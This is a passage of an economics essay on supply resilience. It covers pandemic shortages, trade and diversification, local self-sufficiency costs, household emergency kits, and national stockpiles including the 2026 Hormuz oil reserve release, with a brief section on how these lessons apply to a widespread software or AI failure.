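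Inventories had no visible effect in India, unlike in France. The Indian figures on stocks cover whole industries and not single firms, however, and firms in the sample held less than a month's worth on average. (All these numbers come from the January 2025 version of the paper. Khanna and colleagues report effects in the same direction in a revision of October 2026.)

### Masks, car chips and infant formula

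A shop can run out of something because foreign factories have stopped, because everyone wants more of it at once, or because governments have banned exports. Face masks ran short in 2020 for all three reasons.

China made about half the world's masks before the pandemic, and its lockdown began just as its own hospitals needed far more of them. Although China was the first supplier to fail, it ended up filling much of the gap. Its factories raised output from roughly 20 million masks a day to more than 100 million during February 2020. In French customs data, total imports from China were 20 percent higher in June than in January, according to Lafrogne-Joussier and colleagues. Excluding medical goods, imports from China moved much like imports from elsewhere that spring.

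The surge in demand was the bigger problem, and ordinary self-sufficiency would have done little about it. If demand rises tenfold, a country that normally makes all its own masks can cover only a tenth of its need, and a country that makes half can cover a twentieth. The ability to expand production quickly helps more, but a mask plant that depends on imported fabric may not have it.

Export bans are a much better argument for home production. Germany and France restricted exports of protective equipment in early March 2020, even to their partners in the European Union, and by late April the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories with similar restrictions. Contracts with factories in friendly countries proved less reliable than they had seemed, while governments could at least lay claim to what factories at home produced.

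The shortage of car chips had more to do with forecasting. Carmakers expected a long slump in the spring of 2020 and cancelled orders, and chipmakers gave the capacity to producers of laptops and other electronics. When car sales recovered within months, that capacity was no longer available. A winter storm then shut chip plants in Texas in February 2021, and a fire damaged a Renesas factory in Japan in March. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles in 2021 because of the shortage. A US Commerce Department survey found that the typical chip user's stock had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five.

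American chip plants alone would not have prevented the carmakers' chip shortage. They could have sold the same capacity to the same laptop makers, and some of the plants that failed were American. A government could in principle have ordered a domestic plant to supply carmakers first, but the quickest remedy would have been for carmakers to keep their orders or hold more chips.

Infant formula is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that local supply is safer. The United States made about 98 percent of its own formula, and four companies sold roughly nine-tenths of it. Tariffs of up to 17.5 percent and strict rules on ingredients and labels limited imports. In February 2022 the largest company, Abbott, recalled several products and closed its plant at Sturgis, Michigan, while regulators investigated bacterial infections in babies. By early May, about 43 percent of formula products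 were out of stock in shops.

The Sturgis plant had closed, and the other plants could not quickly make up the difference. Demand for infant formula had not surged as it had for masks, and no foreign government had banned exports. Public food aid made switching brands harder, because each state bought its subsidised formula from a single company until the government relaxed the rules. Officials then let in foreign brands and flew formula over from Europe. The plant reopened in early June, but a storm flooded it within two weeks.

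A self-sufficiency ratio of 98 percent shows where production takes place but not how many plants there are. Supply would have been much safer with ten domestic plants instead of three, or with three domestic plants and few barriers to imports.

### When trade spreads risk and when it brings risk in

Caselli, Koren and colleagues (2019) argue in *Diversification Through Trade* that trade can steady a country's income when a shock such as a drought or a political crisis strikes the whole country, because it can still buy from and sell to places where nothing has gone wrong. In their view, economists had long overlooked such shocks in assuming that trade makes incomes less steady because a country that specialises in copper or cars suffers when that industry does.

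In a model of 25 countries and 24 industries, swings in income up to 2007 were 36 percent smaller on average than they would have been if trade barriers had stayed at their early-1970s level, and about 80 percent smaller in some countries. Specialisation made incomes less steady in just over half the countries, but the benefit of spreading national shocks through trade was on average eight times as large. The OECD's finding that localised economies are less stable rests on the same mechanism.

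The benefit depends on how large foreign shocks are and how closely they coincide with those at home. A simplified version shows how. Suppose a country gets a share m of its supply from abroad, home supply has typical swings of size v, foreign supply has swings k times as large, and r is the correlation between them. Then

*variance of total supply = v² × [(1 − m)² + m²k² + 2m(1 − m)rk]*

The typical swing is the square root of this. With m at 30 percent, trade changes the swing as follows, compared with home supply alone.

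| Correlation between home and foreign shocks | Foreign supply as steady as home supply (k = 1) | Foreign swings twice as large (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −24% | −8% |
| 0.5 | −11% | +13% |
| 1 | no change | +30% |

Sweden in 2020 was near the bottom right of this table because the same shock hit every country and hit Sweden's trading partners harder. But in India, foreign supply was steadier than domestic supply.

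The formula assumes that home and foreign supply can replace each other, but a factory often needs both. Suppose a home supplier and a foreign supplier each fail in 5 percent of years, independently. A factory that can use either supplier stops in 0.25 percent of years, while one that needs a different part from each stops in 9.75 percent. If the two suppliers always fail together, both factories stop in 5 percent of years, and trading no longer affects how often they stop.

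The 36 percent figure deserves some caution. Caselli and colleagues end their analysis in 2007 because their model leaves out the causes of the financial crisis, which hit many countries at once. Their average therefore omits the kind of year when trade does least to spread risk.

Even the pandemic hit countries at different times, and a gap of a few weeks was enough to make trade useful. Chinese GDP fell by about 10 percent in the first quarter of 2020, but China was largely back to work when its trading partners shut down, and *The COVID-19 Pandemic and Chinese Trade Relations* argues that it could then supply what they had stopped producing.

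### What carries over to an AI failure

A faulty update can reach every user of a system within hours, so there may be no such gap. Whether suppliers fail together would then depend on which software they run and hardly at all on which country they are in. A foreign mill could keep delivering after a faulty update had stopped a home mill that ran different software. If the failure were confined to systems used abroad, local production would look at least as good as it did for French firms in February 2020.

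The industries hit hardest would probably differ too. Lockdowns did the least harm where people could work on a computer and the most in kitchens and on building sites. A software failure might well reverse that order, since cooks can work without cloud services, though a restaurant can't serve food if its deliveries stop. This is a guess based on how the work is done, and none of the pandemic studies tested it.

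French companies found new suppliers within weeks, but they had working computers to do it with. If ordering and payment systems had also failed, the losses would surely have been larger than 5 percent, and a second supplier arranged in advance might have been worth far more than it was in 2020.

How long a failure lasts matters as much as where it strikes. Stocks would cover many failures of a few hours or days. Goods already at sea can also help. French firms that used sea freight had no significant relative drop in imports until March, because the voyage from China takes about a month. But those goods still need a working port and trucks to deliver them. If a failure lasted months, its effects could continue after it was repaired, as the broken links in India did. If it lasted years, existing domestic plants would be most valuable at the start, before anyone could build new ones.

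Home production would still help protect a country against export bans. Governments that had lost part of their food or medicine supply to a software failure would have the same reason to restrict exports of the rest as they had with masks in the pandemic. A country with no production of its own would then depend on its stocks and its neighbours' goodwill.

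## How self-sufficient can a household, town or region be, and at what cost?

A town of 10,000 people trades like a very small, very open country. It may have a bakery, a builder's yard and good farmland, but most of what its people buy comes from outside, and they pay for it by selling a few things to outsiders. A self-sufficient town would have some protection that a self-sufficient country can't offer, for instance when a regional power cut or a closed motorway isolates it from the rest of the country, but the cost of that protection rises quickly as the area shrinks.

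### Why small areas pay more

Suppose a town buys 80 percent of its goods from elsewhere, so its domestic share is 0.2. The trade formula that put the American loss from autarky at 1.7 percent implies that this town would lose about 28 percent of its income under autarky, using the same elasticity of 5. With an elasticity of 2, it would lose about 55 percent. The table adds a region and a household, whose domestic shares are guesses.

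| Area | Domestic share | Loss, e = 5 | Loss, e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large country | 0.92 | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Region | 0.50 | 13% | 29% |
| Town | 0.20 | 28% | 55% |
| Household | 0.02 | 54% | 86% |

These figures apply the formula well beyond the evidence behind it. Both elasticities come from trade between countries, and most countries produce a far larger share of what they buy than a town does. A loaf from the next town is a close match for a local one, so for many goods the true elasticity is probably higher and the loss smaller. But the formula also assumes that the town can make some version of everything, which it can't, and that people stay, when many would move. The table is useful for showing how steeply the cost rises, but I wouldn't rely on any single number in the lower rows.

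Part of the reason is the size of the factories. Engineers estimate the cost of a plant with a rule of thumb, that building cost grows with capacity to the power 0.6. The rule fits tanks and pipes best, because the metal in a tank depends on its surface and what it holds depends on its volume. If *n* small plants replace one large plant with the same total capacity, then

*building cost per unit of capacity = cost in the large plant × n^0.4*

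Ten small plants therefore cost about 2.5 times as much as one large plant, and a hundred cost about 6.3 times as much. To guard against another infant formula shortage, the United States could have ten plants instead of three, which by this rule would cost about 60 percent more to build. That could be a reasonable price, but building a formula plant in every town would cost too much.

Small areas also have less variety than a country, which usually has several climates and soils. A town may have one river and one kind of soil, and a single hailstorm can ruin its whole harvest. If a hundred districts had independent harvests that each varied by 20 percent, their combined harvest would vary by only 2 percent. Real harvests rise and fall together to some extent, so pooling them reduces the variation by less than this, but a district on its own gets no reduction.

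Some goods and services are no cheaper when produced on a large scale. Bread is bulky and goes stale, which is why bakeries survive in small towns, and barbers have to work near their customers.

### How much food can come from nearby?

If the world kept its present fields and diets but sent every harvest to the nearest people who needed it, only 22 to 28 percent of people could get their wheat, rice, millet or beans from within 100 km, and only 11 to 16 percent could get their maize or cassava from within that distance. For wheat and similar cereals, half the world's people would need supplies from more than 900 km away, and a quarter from more than 5,200 km away. Most of Europe and North America could be supplied from within 500 km, while in nearly all of sub-Saharan Africa the distance would be up to 5,000 km.

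This calculation covers six types of crop and leaves out meat, dairy and animal feed. The six supply over 70 percent of food energy in Bangladesh but less than 20 percent in Belgium, so they are a poor guide to what Belgians could eat. The calculation also assumes that farmers keep growing what they grow today, although they would plant different things if they had to feed their neighbours. *Regional food self-sufficiency potential in the European Alpine space* modelled 48 classes of crop, along with the feed that livestock need. It concluded that the Alpine region could grow much more of its own food without new farmland, by farming some land more intensively and changing the use of other land. The potential varied a great deal between areas within the region.

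Whole countries often fall short too. Jonas Stehl and colleagues compared food production in 186 countries with the needs of a healthy diet made up of seven food groups (University of Göttingen, *International cooperation needed for healthy sustainable diets*, 2025). Only Guyana produced enough of all seven. China and Vietnam produced enough of six, one country in seven managed at least five, and six countries, mostly in the Middle East, couldn't meet their needs in any group. Only a quarter of countries grew enough vegetables. But people can live for a long time on a dull diet with plenty of grain, so in an emergency lasting months, the supply of staple crops matters more than the number of food groups.

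Cities grow very little of their own food. *Mapping the production-consumption gap of an urban food system* cites a finding by Grewal and Grewal that Cleveland, Ohio, met only about 0.1 percent of its food needs. Production of fruit and vegetables is higher in some British towns. According to *Estimating food production in an urban landscape*, three urban areas with about 595,000 people grow around 13.4 kg per person a year, enough for 33 days at the recommended five portions a day if people eat every part of the crop. But fruit and vegetables contain little energy. If a kilogram of mixed garden produce has about 400 calories, each person's share of a year's harvest would meet their energy needs for a little over two days.

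For *Food production and resource use of urban farms and gardens* (Dorr, Hawes and colleagues, 2023), growers at 72 sites in France, Germany, Poland, Britain and the United States recorded their harvests from March to October 2019. The average yield was 1.9 kg per square metre and the median 1.5 kg. At the median yield, growing a person's recommended fruit and vegetables would take about 100 square metres, the size of a small back garden. Growing all of a person's food energy would take around 1,400 square metres, assuming 400 calories per kilogram. A good British wheat field, with fertiliser, produces only about 0.8 kg per square metre, but wheat is so rich in energy that about 300 square metres would feed one person. A town that wants to feed itself in a crisis should therefore look first at the fields around it and at whether it can store and mill the grain.

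Gardens also take a lot of work. In *Productivity, resource efficiency and financial savings*, Csortan, Ward and Roetman (2020) had 34 households in South Australia log their hours, spending, water and harvests. Together the households spent 2,457 hours producing 3,479 kg of food, or about 42 minutes per kilogram. The food would have cost A$28,076 in supermarkets. After running costs, the median garden returned A$9.91 per hour of work, about half the minimum wage of A$18.93, and 82 percent of the gardens would have lost money if the households had paid that wage for the work.

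These results suggest a premium of roughly A$930 per person a year for growing the recommended amount of fruit and vegetables, before the cost of setting up the garden. At 42 minutes per kilogram, growing that much takes a little over 100 hours a year, and each hour returns about A$9 less than the minimum wage. For somebody who enjoys gardening and wouldn't otherwise be at work, this premium might be close to zero. Saving money came fifth among the gardeners' reasons for growing food, behind fresh produce, enjoyment, health and a connection with nature.

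The true cost could also be higher than A$930, because these gardeners volunteered for the study and kept careful records, so they were probably better at gardening than most. Csortan and colleagues also cite a study of 50 gardens in Ontario that ran at a loss even before counting labour. Judging by the median figures, larger gardens also took less work per kilogram, about 20 minutes in those over 100 square metres compared with about 50 minutes in those under 20 square metres.

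Most of the Australian gardens' irrigation water came from the mains, so in a dry summer, a failure that stopped the water company's pumps would soon leave the crops short of water.

### Keeping the lights on and the taps running

A household can produce electricity more easily than food. In the mid-2020s a typical British rooftop solar system with a battery cost about £10,000 to £13,000. An American one, which is usually larger and more expensive to install, cost roughly $30,000 to $40,000 before any subsidy. Panels alone give little protection, because most systems shut down when the grid does to avoid electrocuting repair workers. To keep running, a home needs a battery and a switch that disconnects it from the grid.

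The panels may pay for themselves through lower bills, which leaves the battery and switch as the insurance. Suppose these cost $12,000 and last 12 years, or $1,000 a year without interest, and provide 10 kilowatt-hours a day during a blackout. Whether that is worth it depends on the value of a kilowatt-hour during a blackout, and estimates vary widely. For short power cuts at peak times in winter, British electricity planners have long used about £17 (roughly $22), dozens of times the normal price. Households in the north-eastern United States, asked about a ten-day winter blackout, were willing to pay only about $2 per kilowatt-hour for a small emergency supply.

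To be worth its cost, the battery has to cover four or five days of blackout a year at $22, or 50 days at $2. Americans typically lose power for several hours a year and the British for less than one. Even a two-week blackout every 20 years would average only 0.7 days a year. If the battery also saves its owner $700 a year by charging when power is cheap, the premium falls to $300, but the battery still has to cover more than a day of blackout a year at $22. The answer is different for a household with a home dialysis machine.

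A shared system can be much cheaper if it protects only what everyone needs. A microgrid is a local network with its own generators or batteries that can disconnect from the main grid and keep running. American microgrids typically cost $2 million to $4 million per megawatt in the late 2010s, with community systems toward the lower end. Suppose one megawatt would run the water pumps, a clinic, the phone masts, a food shop and a bakery in our town of 10,000. A $3 million microgrid would then cost $15 per person a year over 20 years, plus interest, fuel and upkeep. A battery in each of the town's 4,000 or so homes would cost about $400 per person.

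| | Yearly cost | Days of blackout a year needed, at $2 per kWh | At $22 per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home battery, backup only | $1,000 per home | 50 | 4.5 |
| One-megawatt town microgrid | $150,000 per town | 3.1 | 0.3 |

The two-week blackout every 20 years would justify the microgrid at the higher value but not at the lower one. The higher value seems more appropriate here, since the first kilowatt-hours go to the pumps and the clinic. But the table's figures hold only if the microgrid runs at full output throughout the blackout. If it burns diesel and the town has fuel for three days, only three of the fourteen days should be counted as a benefit.

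The case for sharing is even stronger for water. A person needs about 3 litres a day to drink but in Britain uses around 140, mostly for washing and flushing, and hardly anybody has room to store a fortnight's supply at that rate. Backup power at the waterworks keeps every tap in town running, though the works also needs enough chlorine or another disinfectant on site.

### What no town can make

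A town of 10,000 probably has about 50 people with type 1 diabetes, who would die without insulin. A town that size couldn't run an insulin factory for 50 patients or make its own computer chips. A decent local workshop can make some spare parts, such as a bracket or a shaft, and perhaps repair a gearbox, but it can't make bearings or a tractor's electronic controller.

Fertiliser looks more promising, because the nitrogen comes from the air. A large modern ammonia plant makes around 700,000 tonnes a year. If the town's farms used 150 kg of nitrogen on each of 5,000 hectares, they would need about 900 tonnes of ammonia a year, roughly one 800th of that output. By the engineers' rule, a plant that small would cost 14 or 15 times as much per tonne of capacity to build, though the rule is unreliable over so wide a range and small electric plants may do better. A region with a million people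 could share a much larger plant, at perhaps two to three times the cost per tonne of a full-sized one.

Insulin and tractor controllers take up little space, but running out of them would do serious harm. A cool cupboard could hold several months of insulin for all 50 patients. Bread, milk and water are bulky and needed daily, but a town can produce them. It makes sense for a town to store the small goods and produce the bulky ones, which would cost much less than the formula's 28 percent.

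### The case for local economies

Most people who argue for local production have reasons besides safety. The Transition movement, which began in the English town of Totnes in 2006, encourages towns to grow more food, generate more power and spend more money locally. Its supporters hope for stronger communities, lower emissions and less dependence on distant companies. Food campaigners similarly argue that small farms and local markets give growers more say than contracts with large buyers do.

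The economic part of the case concerns what happens to money after it arrives. If people in a town spend a fixed share of each pound with local producers, who do the same in turn, then

*total local income = new money from outside ÷ (1 − share spent locally)*

When people spend 20 percent of their income locally, £100 from a tourist creates £125 of local income. At 40 percent, it creates £167. The extra £42 may be a real gain in a town with empty workshops and people looking for work. If everyone is already busy, though, a baker who takes on more local trade has to give up other work, and prices rise instead of output. The next town also loses the customers that this one keeps. If every town did the same, they would trade little with each other, and all would move closer to autarky and the losses it brings.

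Growing food causes more emissions than moving it, so the claim that local food lowers emissions is weaker than it sounds. Local food can help when the crop suits the climate and less of it is wasted. Tomatoes grown in a heated greenhouse could easily cause more emissions than tomatoes trucked a long way.

The social benefits are harder to price and may well be the largest. Many of the sites that Dorr and colleagues studied exist mainly for purposes other than producing food. Six farms on public housing estates in New York train and employ young people who live in public housing, and give the produce away to residents. Two sites in Paris are school gardens. If a city already thinks such places are worth their cost, any protection they provide adds no cost. The same is true for the Australian who likes being outdoors. I think this is the best argument for small-scale local production. It doesn't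 apply on a large scale, because few people want to spend all their free time growing food, and a city that turned its parks into potato fields would lose what people now use the parks for.

Gardens may also be worth more in a crisis than the food they normally produce. A town with a few hundred experienced growers has seeds, tools and people who can teach, and could grow more food the following season. That would help in a failure that lasted a year, but not during the first month.

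### Three days or a week of supplies at home

Storing supplies at home is the cheapest protection for the first days of a failure. In March 2025 the European Union proposed that every member state develop a 72-hour survival kit for its citizens, with food, water and copies of identity documents (Tidey, 2025, *Brussels asks EU citizens to put together a 72-hour emergency kit*). In *Basics of home preparedness*, Sweden's civil defence agency, MCF, advises households to be able to manage for at least a week.

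None of these bodies gives a price, but Consumer NZ's *How to make a home emergency kit* prices every item in a three-day kit for one person in New Zealand. Without the optional extras, the kit costs about NZ$240. Nine tinned meals cost NZ$25 and 15 litres of water NZ$9.49. The most expensive item is a pair of toilet buckets at NZ$70. Because food and water are a small part of the total, four more days of both would add only about NZ$40.

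A family of four would pay about NZ$450 for three days of emergency supplies, or around NZ$615 for a week at the same prices. Replacing all of the week's supplies every five years would cost about NZ$125 a year, or an eighth of one percent of an income of NZ$100,000. The real figure should be lower, since torches last longer than five years and people can eat the tins before they expire. In *Livsmedel vid kris*, the Swedish food agency Livsmedelsverket recommends ordinary food, such as 500 grams of quick-cooking pasta or rice and 550 grams of crispbread and biscuits per adult for the week.

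Official preparedness advice fits an AI or cloud failure surprisingly well. *Frequently asked questions about self-preparedness*, from Norway's civil protection agency DSB, tells people to prepare for a week in which electricity, water, sewage, the internet, mobile networks and payments may not work normally. Cash is the backup for payments. Krisinformation.se, the Swedish government's emergency information site, passes on the central bank's recommendation of 1,000 kronor per adult for a week. *Vraag en antwoord eerste 72 uur*, from the Dutch safety region Midden- en West-Brabant, suggests €70 per adult and €30 per child for 72 hours. Cash is useful only if shops can open their tills and have goods to sell.

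Sweden recommends that people on long-term treatment keep a month's supply of prescription medicines, but nothing else in the kit is meant to last beyond the week. MCF says it's impossible to know exactly what happens after that, but that society will have had time to gather its resources. That is a fair assumption about a storm, when help can come from the next region, but it is less safe if the next region has lost the same systems.

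The kits also help people who don't have one. A household with a week's food needn't join the rush to the shops on the first morning, so more is left for others, and the emergency services can concentrate on people who can't cope alone. This works only if people buy the supplies in normal times, because a million families shopping for kits on the day of the failure would cause a shortage themselves.

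Only 10 percent of 1,006 adults surveyed for the Oslo Red Cross report *Når egenberedskap blir et privilegium* said their household had a full emergency store, while 51 percent had part of one and 38 percent had nothing. High earners were twice as likely as low earners to have a full store. Sweden has for years advised households to store food and water, but in a December 2025 survey by Livsmedelsverket, the Swedish Food Agency, only 48 percent of people knew that the advice was to keep a week's supply.

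Price seems to be a fairly small part of why households lack a full store of supplies. The most common reason in Oslo was that people hadn't got round to it or had other priorities, at 47 percent. Another 22 percent had no room. The Oslo Røde Kors report proposes that neighbours store supplies together in cellars and buy heaters and first-aid kits jointly. That would save money as well as space, because a kit for four people costs less than twice as much as a kit for one, according to Consumer NZ in New Zealand.

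## What protection do stockpiles and standby capacity buy, and for how much?

A household's emergency kit runs out within days. Governments store food, fuel and medicines for the months after that. Some governments publish the cost, which is usually between a few dollars and a few tens of dollars per person a year. That buys a fixed number of days of supply and is far less than moving whole industries home would cost.

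### What a reserve costs per person

A stockpile has four yearly costs: the interest the money tied up in it could have earned elsewhere, storage in a tank or warehouse, spoilage, and rotation, which means selling goods before they spoil and buying fresh ones.

*yearly cost = value of the stock × (interest rate + share lost to spoilage and rotation) + storage*

The purchase price itself isn't part of the premium, because the country still owns the goods and can sell them later.

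A rich country that imports all its oil and uses 10 barrels per person a year would need about 2.5 barrels per person for a 90-day stock. Brent crude, the usual benchmark, cost $95.66 a barrel on 30 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Oil falls and marks first monthly loss since June* (2026). The table compares this oil stock with 90 days of wheat at 2,300 calories a day, the average that Swiss planners use (SwissCommunity's *Switzerland's emergency stocks*). The other figures are round assumptions: 4 percent interest, wheat at $250 a tonne, storage at $3 a barrel or $25 a tonne, and yearly losses of 1 percent for oil and 3 percent for wheat.

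| Per person, for 90 days | Oil | Wheat |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 2.5 barrels | 61 kg |
| Value | $236 | $15 |
| Interest | $9.40 | $0.60 |
| Storage | $7.40 | $1.50 |
| Spoilage and rotation | $2.40 | $0.50 |
| Yearly cost | about $19 | about $2.60 |

A country could store enough wheat to keep everyone alive for three months for roughly the price of a loaf of bread per person a year, though a diet of plain wheat would be grim. Storing oil costs more, partly because oil prices were high in late 2026. At the early July price of about $71 a barrel, it would have cost $16 per person a year.

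The benefit depends on how long the stock lasts and what people would otherwise go without:

*benefit in an emergency = days of supply × value of each day saved*

A day of stored supply is worth what people would pay for the goods during the shortage, minus the cost of replacing them afterwards. If a shortage triples the price of oil, each stored barrel saves $191, and the whole reserve saves about $470 per person. The annual premium of $19 per person is then worth paying if such an emergency happens at least once every 25 years. A government that supplies ambulances and food trucks first would probably get more value from each barrel than its market price.

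### How much to store, and when to release it

A reserve is most valuable when the goods are hard to replace quickly. If a new supplier can deliver within 60 days, the last 30 days of a 90-day stock add little protection. If replacing the goods requires a new plant that takes four years to build, a few months of stock may not be enough, but each day of it is very valuable.

The thiamin in British flour all comes from China, and it is close to ideal for stockpiling. The law requires 2.4 grams per tonne of flour, and British mills make about 4 million tonnes of flour a year, so a year's supply of thiamin would weigh about 10 tonnes and fit on one truck.

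A small reserve can prevent much of the loss from a shortage if a government spreads its use over the whole period. In the German gas model, with an elasticity of 0.05, a 30 percent cut in supply reduces output by 11.3 percent, while a 20 percent cut reduces it by only 2.7 percent. If the 30 percent cut lasts 90 days, a reserve equal to nine days of normal gas use would fill a third of the gap, and using it evenly would reduce the cut to 20 percent.

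| Use of the reserve | Output lost over 90 days |
|---|---|
| No reserve | 10.2 days' worth |
| Fill the whole gap for 30 days, then nothing | 6.8 days' worth |
| Fill a third of the gap every day | 2.4 days' worth |

A reserve of nine days' worth of gas prevents the loss of nearly eight days of the whole economy's output, because the first gas released goes to the users who can least do without it. Doubling the reserve would save only about two more days of output.

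Nobody knows at the start of a shortage how long it will last. The usual economic rule is to release a barrel when it is worth more today than it is likely to be later, after allowing for interest and storage costs. The risk that the shortage will last longer or get worse is a reason to wait. But firms and households find substitutes as the months pass, so a barrel is often most useful early.

Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser, in *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices* (1977), gave another reason to store goods that come from a cartel. Buyers with a reserve need the goods less urgently the next year, so the cartel can't charge them as much, and the reserve may pay for itself even if supply never stops. This argument may apply to oil or Chinese minerals, but it doesn't apply to a software fault, where there is no seller setting a price.

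Public reserves also displace private ones, as Brian Wright and Jeffrey Williams showed in *The Roles of Public and Private Storage in Managing Oil Import Disruptions* (1982). Traders store oil to sell at a high price in a shortage. If they expect the government to sell its own oil then, they expect a smaller price rise and store less. For example, if companies hold 30 days of supply and cut their stocks to 15 when the government adds 60, the government pays for 60 days of supply but the country's total rises by only 45.

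Price controls discourage private storage even more. In the example above, holding a barrel costs about $7.80 a year. If shortages triple the price, a trader breaks even when one comes every 25 years. If the trader expects the government to cap the price at $150, the gain falls to $54 a barrel, and shortages would have to come every seven years for the trader to break even. Governments find it hard to promise that they will never cap prices in a crisis, which is a good argument for holding some stocks themselves or requiring companies to do so.

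### Switzerland, Finland and the 90-day rule

Switzerland requires companies to keep a reserve of certain essential goods if they import at least a minimum amount of them or are the first to sell them in the country. About 280 companies were doing so at the end of 2025. According to the Federal Office for National Economic Supply's *Strategic stockpiling*, the companies own the goods and rotate them through their normal sales, while the government guarantees the bank loans that pay for them.

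The Office's *Report on Strategic Stockpiling 2023* (2023) puts the value of Switzerland's stocks at CHF 3.6 billion at the end of 2022, four-fifths of it energy. They covered three to four months of basic foods and four and a half months of petrol, diesel and heating oil. The country has no large gas stores, so it keeps extra heating oil for boilers that can burn either fuel. The system cost CHF 116 million in 2022, or CHF 13 per person, down from CHF 43 per person in 1995, mostly because the country now holds less oil. Consumers pay for it through slightly higher prices.

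The premium of CHF 13 per person depends on very low interest rates. A rise of 3 percentage points would add about CHF 12, nearly doubling it.

In autumn 2022, when low water on the Rhine and trouble on the railways threatened oil deliveries, compulsory stocks met normal demand throughout (the Office's *Portrait NES*). Between 2019 and 2022, the country drew on its medicine stocks 416 times to fill gaps in supply. The choice of what to stock depends partly on taste. When the government proposed dropping coffee, which has almost no calories, suppliers and drinkers objected, and it remained in the stocks.

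Finland stores more grain, nine months' worth, along with five months of oil products, according to Nordic Labour Journal's *Finnish preparedness*. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025* puts the cost of stockpiling in 2025 at €40 million, which is about €7 per resident, or €4.53 without the cost of capital. The difference implies a capital cost of less than 1 percent of the agency's €1.97 billion balance sheet, most of which is stocks. At a 4 percent cost of capital, stockpiling would cost roughly €18 per resident, similar to the oil example above.

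Finns pay for stockpiles through a fee, charged mainly on electricity, that also funds other preparations. The agency's *Funding* puts the revenue at €66 million in 2026 and €92 million (about €16 per resident) in 2027. The full cost may be higher, because Finland's state auditors found in *Funding base for security of supply* (2025) that ministries do not track their spending on security of supply and that the state budget does not list it separately.

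The best-known international reserve is for oil. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which industrial countries founded in 1974 after the first oil crisis, requires net-importing members to hold stocks equal to 90 days of the previous year's net imports. Governments can hold the oil themselves or make companies hold it. The rule sets a total volume but doesn't require any particular mix of crude oil, diesel and jet fuel, an omission that mattered a great deal in 2026.

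### Medical reserves before and during the pandemic

Medical stockpiles did badly in 2020, mainly because they held too little or the wrong things. In March 2020 the US Strategic National Stockpile had about 12 million N95 masks, while health officials estimated that a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion. The stockpile had given out tens of millions of masks in the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. For much of the 2010s, nearly half of its budget went to anthrax vaccine. The country spent that money each year to insure against a different disaster from the one that occurred, a mismatch known as basis risk.

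Britain had prepared for influenza, and its stores held less than two weeks' supply of most of the protective equipment it needed for Covid-19. The National Audit Office found that the government spent £12.5 billion on 32 billion items of protective equipment between February and July 2020. The same items would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices.

Storing all of it in advance would still have been expensive. If the equipment lasts five years, replacing it costs £500 million a year. Interest at 4 percent adds £100 million, and storage perhaps £50 million. Paying £650 million a year to save £10 billion is worthwhile only if such a pandemic happens at least once every 15 years or so. A third of the stock would have cost around £220 million a year and covered the first two months, when Chinese factories were still expanding and equipment was hardest to buy.

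Finland was one of the few countries with masks in its warehouses, and it began handing them out in March 2020. Some were past their printed expiry date but still usable. The national stockpiling agency then bought replacements in a hurry, found that many weren't good enough for hospitals, and lost its chief executive over the deal.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The largest test of any reserve began at the end of February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran and Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Gulf. According to the March issue of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026), oil flows through the strait fell from around 20 million barrels a day to a trickle, the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market.

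On 6 March the IEA had no plans yet to release oil stocks. Its director, Fatih Birol, said there was plenty of oil in the market and the problem was logistics (Argus' *IEA's Birol says no plans to release oil stocks yet* (2026)). Five days later the IEA's members agreed to release 400 million barrels, more than twice the 183 million of 2022 (Bloomberg's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026)). The detailed pledges the IEA (2026) published soon afterwards came to 426 million barrels, of which 280 million was to come from government stocks, 119 million from company stocks, and the rest from extra production in Canada and Mexico.

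Four hundred million barrels equals 20 days of normal oil traffic through the strait. But some Gulf oil got out by other routes, and high prices cut demand, so the reserve had to fill only part of the gap. The reserve oil also came out slowly. By mid-May, countries had released about 164 million barrels (Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace*), while Gulf producers had lost more than a billion barrels (Biller, in *Global oil stocks deplete at record pace as supply losses mount*).

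Prices stayed high and unstable, with crude oil swinging between $144 and less than $100 a barrel in the spring. They fell sharply in mid-June when the United States and Iran agreed to reopen the Strait of Hormuz (Swagath, 2026, *Brent crude falls after US and Iran agree on Strait of Hormuz*). The agreement soon broke down, and North Sea crude rose from about $71 at the start of July to $105 on July 23, according to the IEA's August *Oil Market Report*. Brent was still above $95 at the end of November.

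It is hard to tell how much the release helped, because news of the war kept moving prices. In the first two months, the release added about 2.6 million barrels a day, or 2.5 percent of world demand. If a 10 percent price rise cuts oil use by 1 percent in the short run, the price would have been about a quarter higher without that oil, for example $125 instead of $100. This rough estimate is probably too high, since companies would have sold more of their own stocks if governments had sold less. Even that increase is smaller than the $40 range in which crude traded during July as hopes for peace rose and fell.

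Releasing the stocks slowly looks wise in hindsight. The crisis was still going on in October, when IEA members had roughly 1.1 billion barrels of emergency stocks left (Fitzgerald, *IEA members support faster release of reserve oil stocks*, 2026). In November the IEA expected an oil surplus in the last quarter, mainly because Gulf exports were recovering. Another 71 million barrels of the release were due by the end of February, almost a year after the pledge (BNN Bloomberg, *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover*, 2026).

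The reserve was weakest in refined fuels such as diesel and jet fuel. About 70 percent of the pledged oil was crude, including the entire American share of 172 million barrels. Crude has to be refined before people can use it, and war had damaged refineries in the Gulf and Russia. In July, the world's refineries processed nearly 5 million barrels a day less than a year earlier. Jet fuel prices nearly tripled in the spring, and by October diesel was at record prices in many countries. The IEA then agreed to speed up the release and put diesel first, as Abnett and Hansen (2026) describe in *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*. Only 15 million barrels of the November remainder were diesel, about half a day of the world's diesel use.

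Other goods had no comparable shared reserve. The IEA's 90-day rule does not cover liquefied natural gas (LNG) or urea fertiliser, although before the war the strait carried about a fifth of the world's LNG and perhaps a third of the urea shipped by sea.

Hormuz was an easier test of distribution than an AI failure would be, because orders, payments and tankers outside the war zone kept working throughout. It still suggests storing supplies in the form people need. Crude oil is cheap to keep in a salt cavern, but a country can use it only if pipelines, refineries and their control systems are running. A water company with diesel in its own tank depends on far fewer systems.

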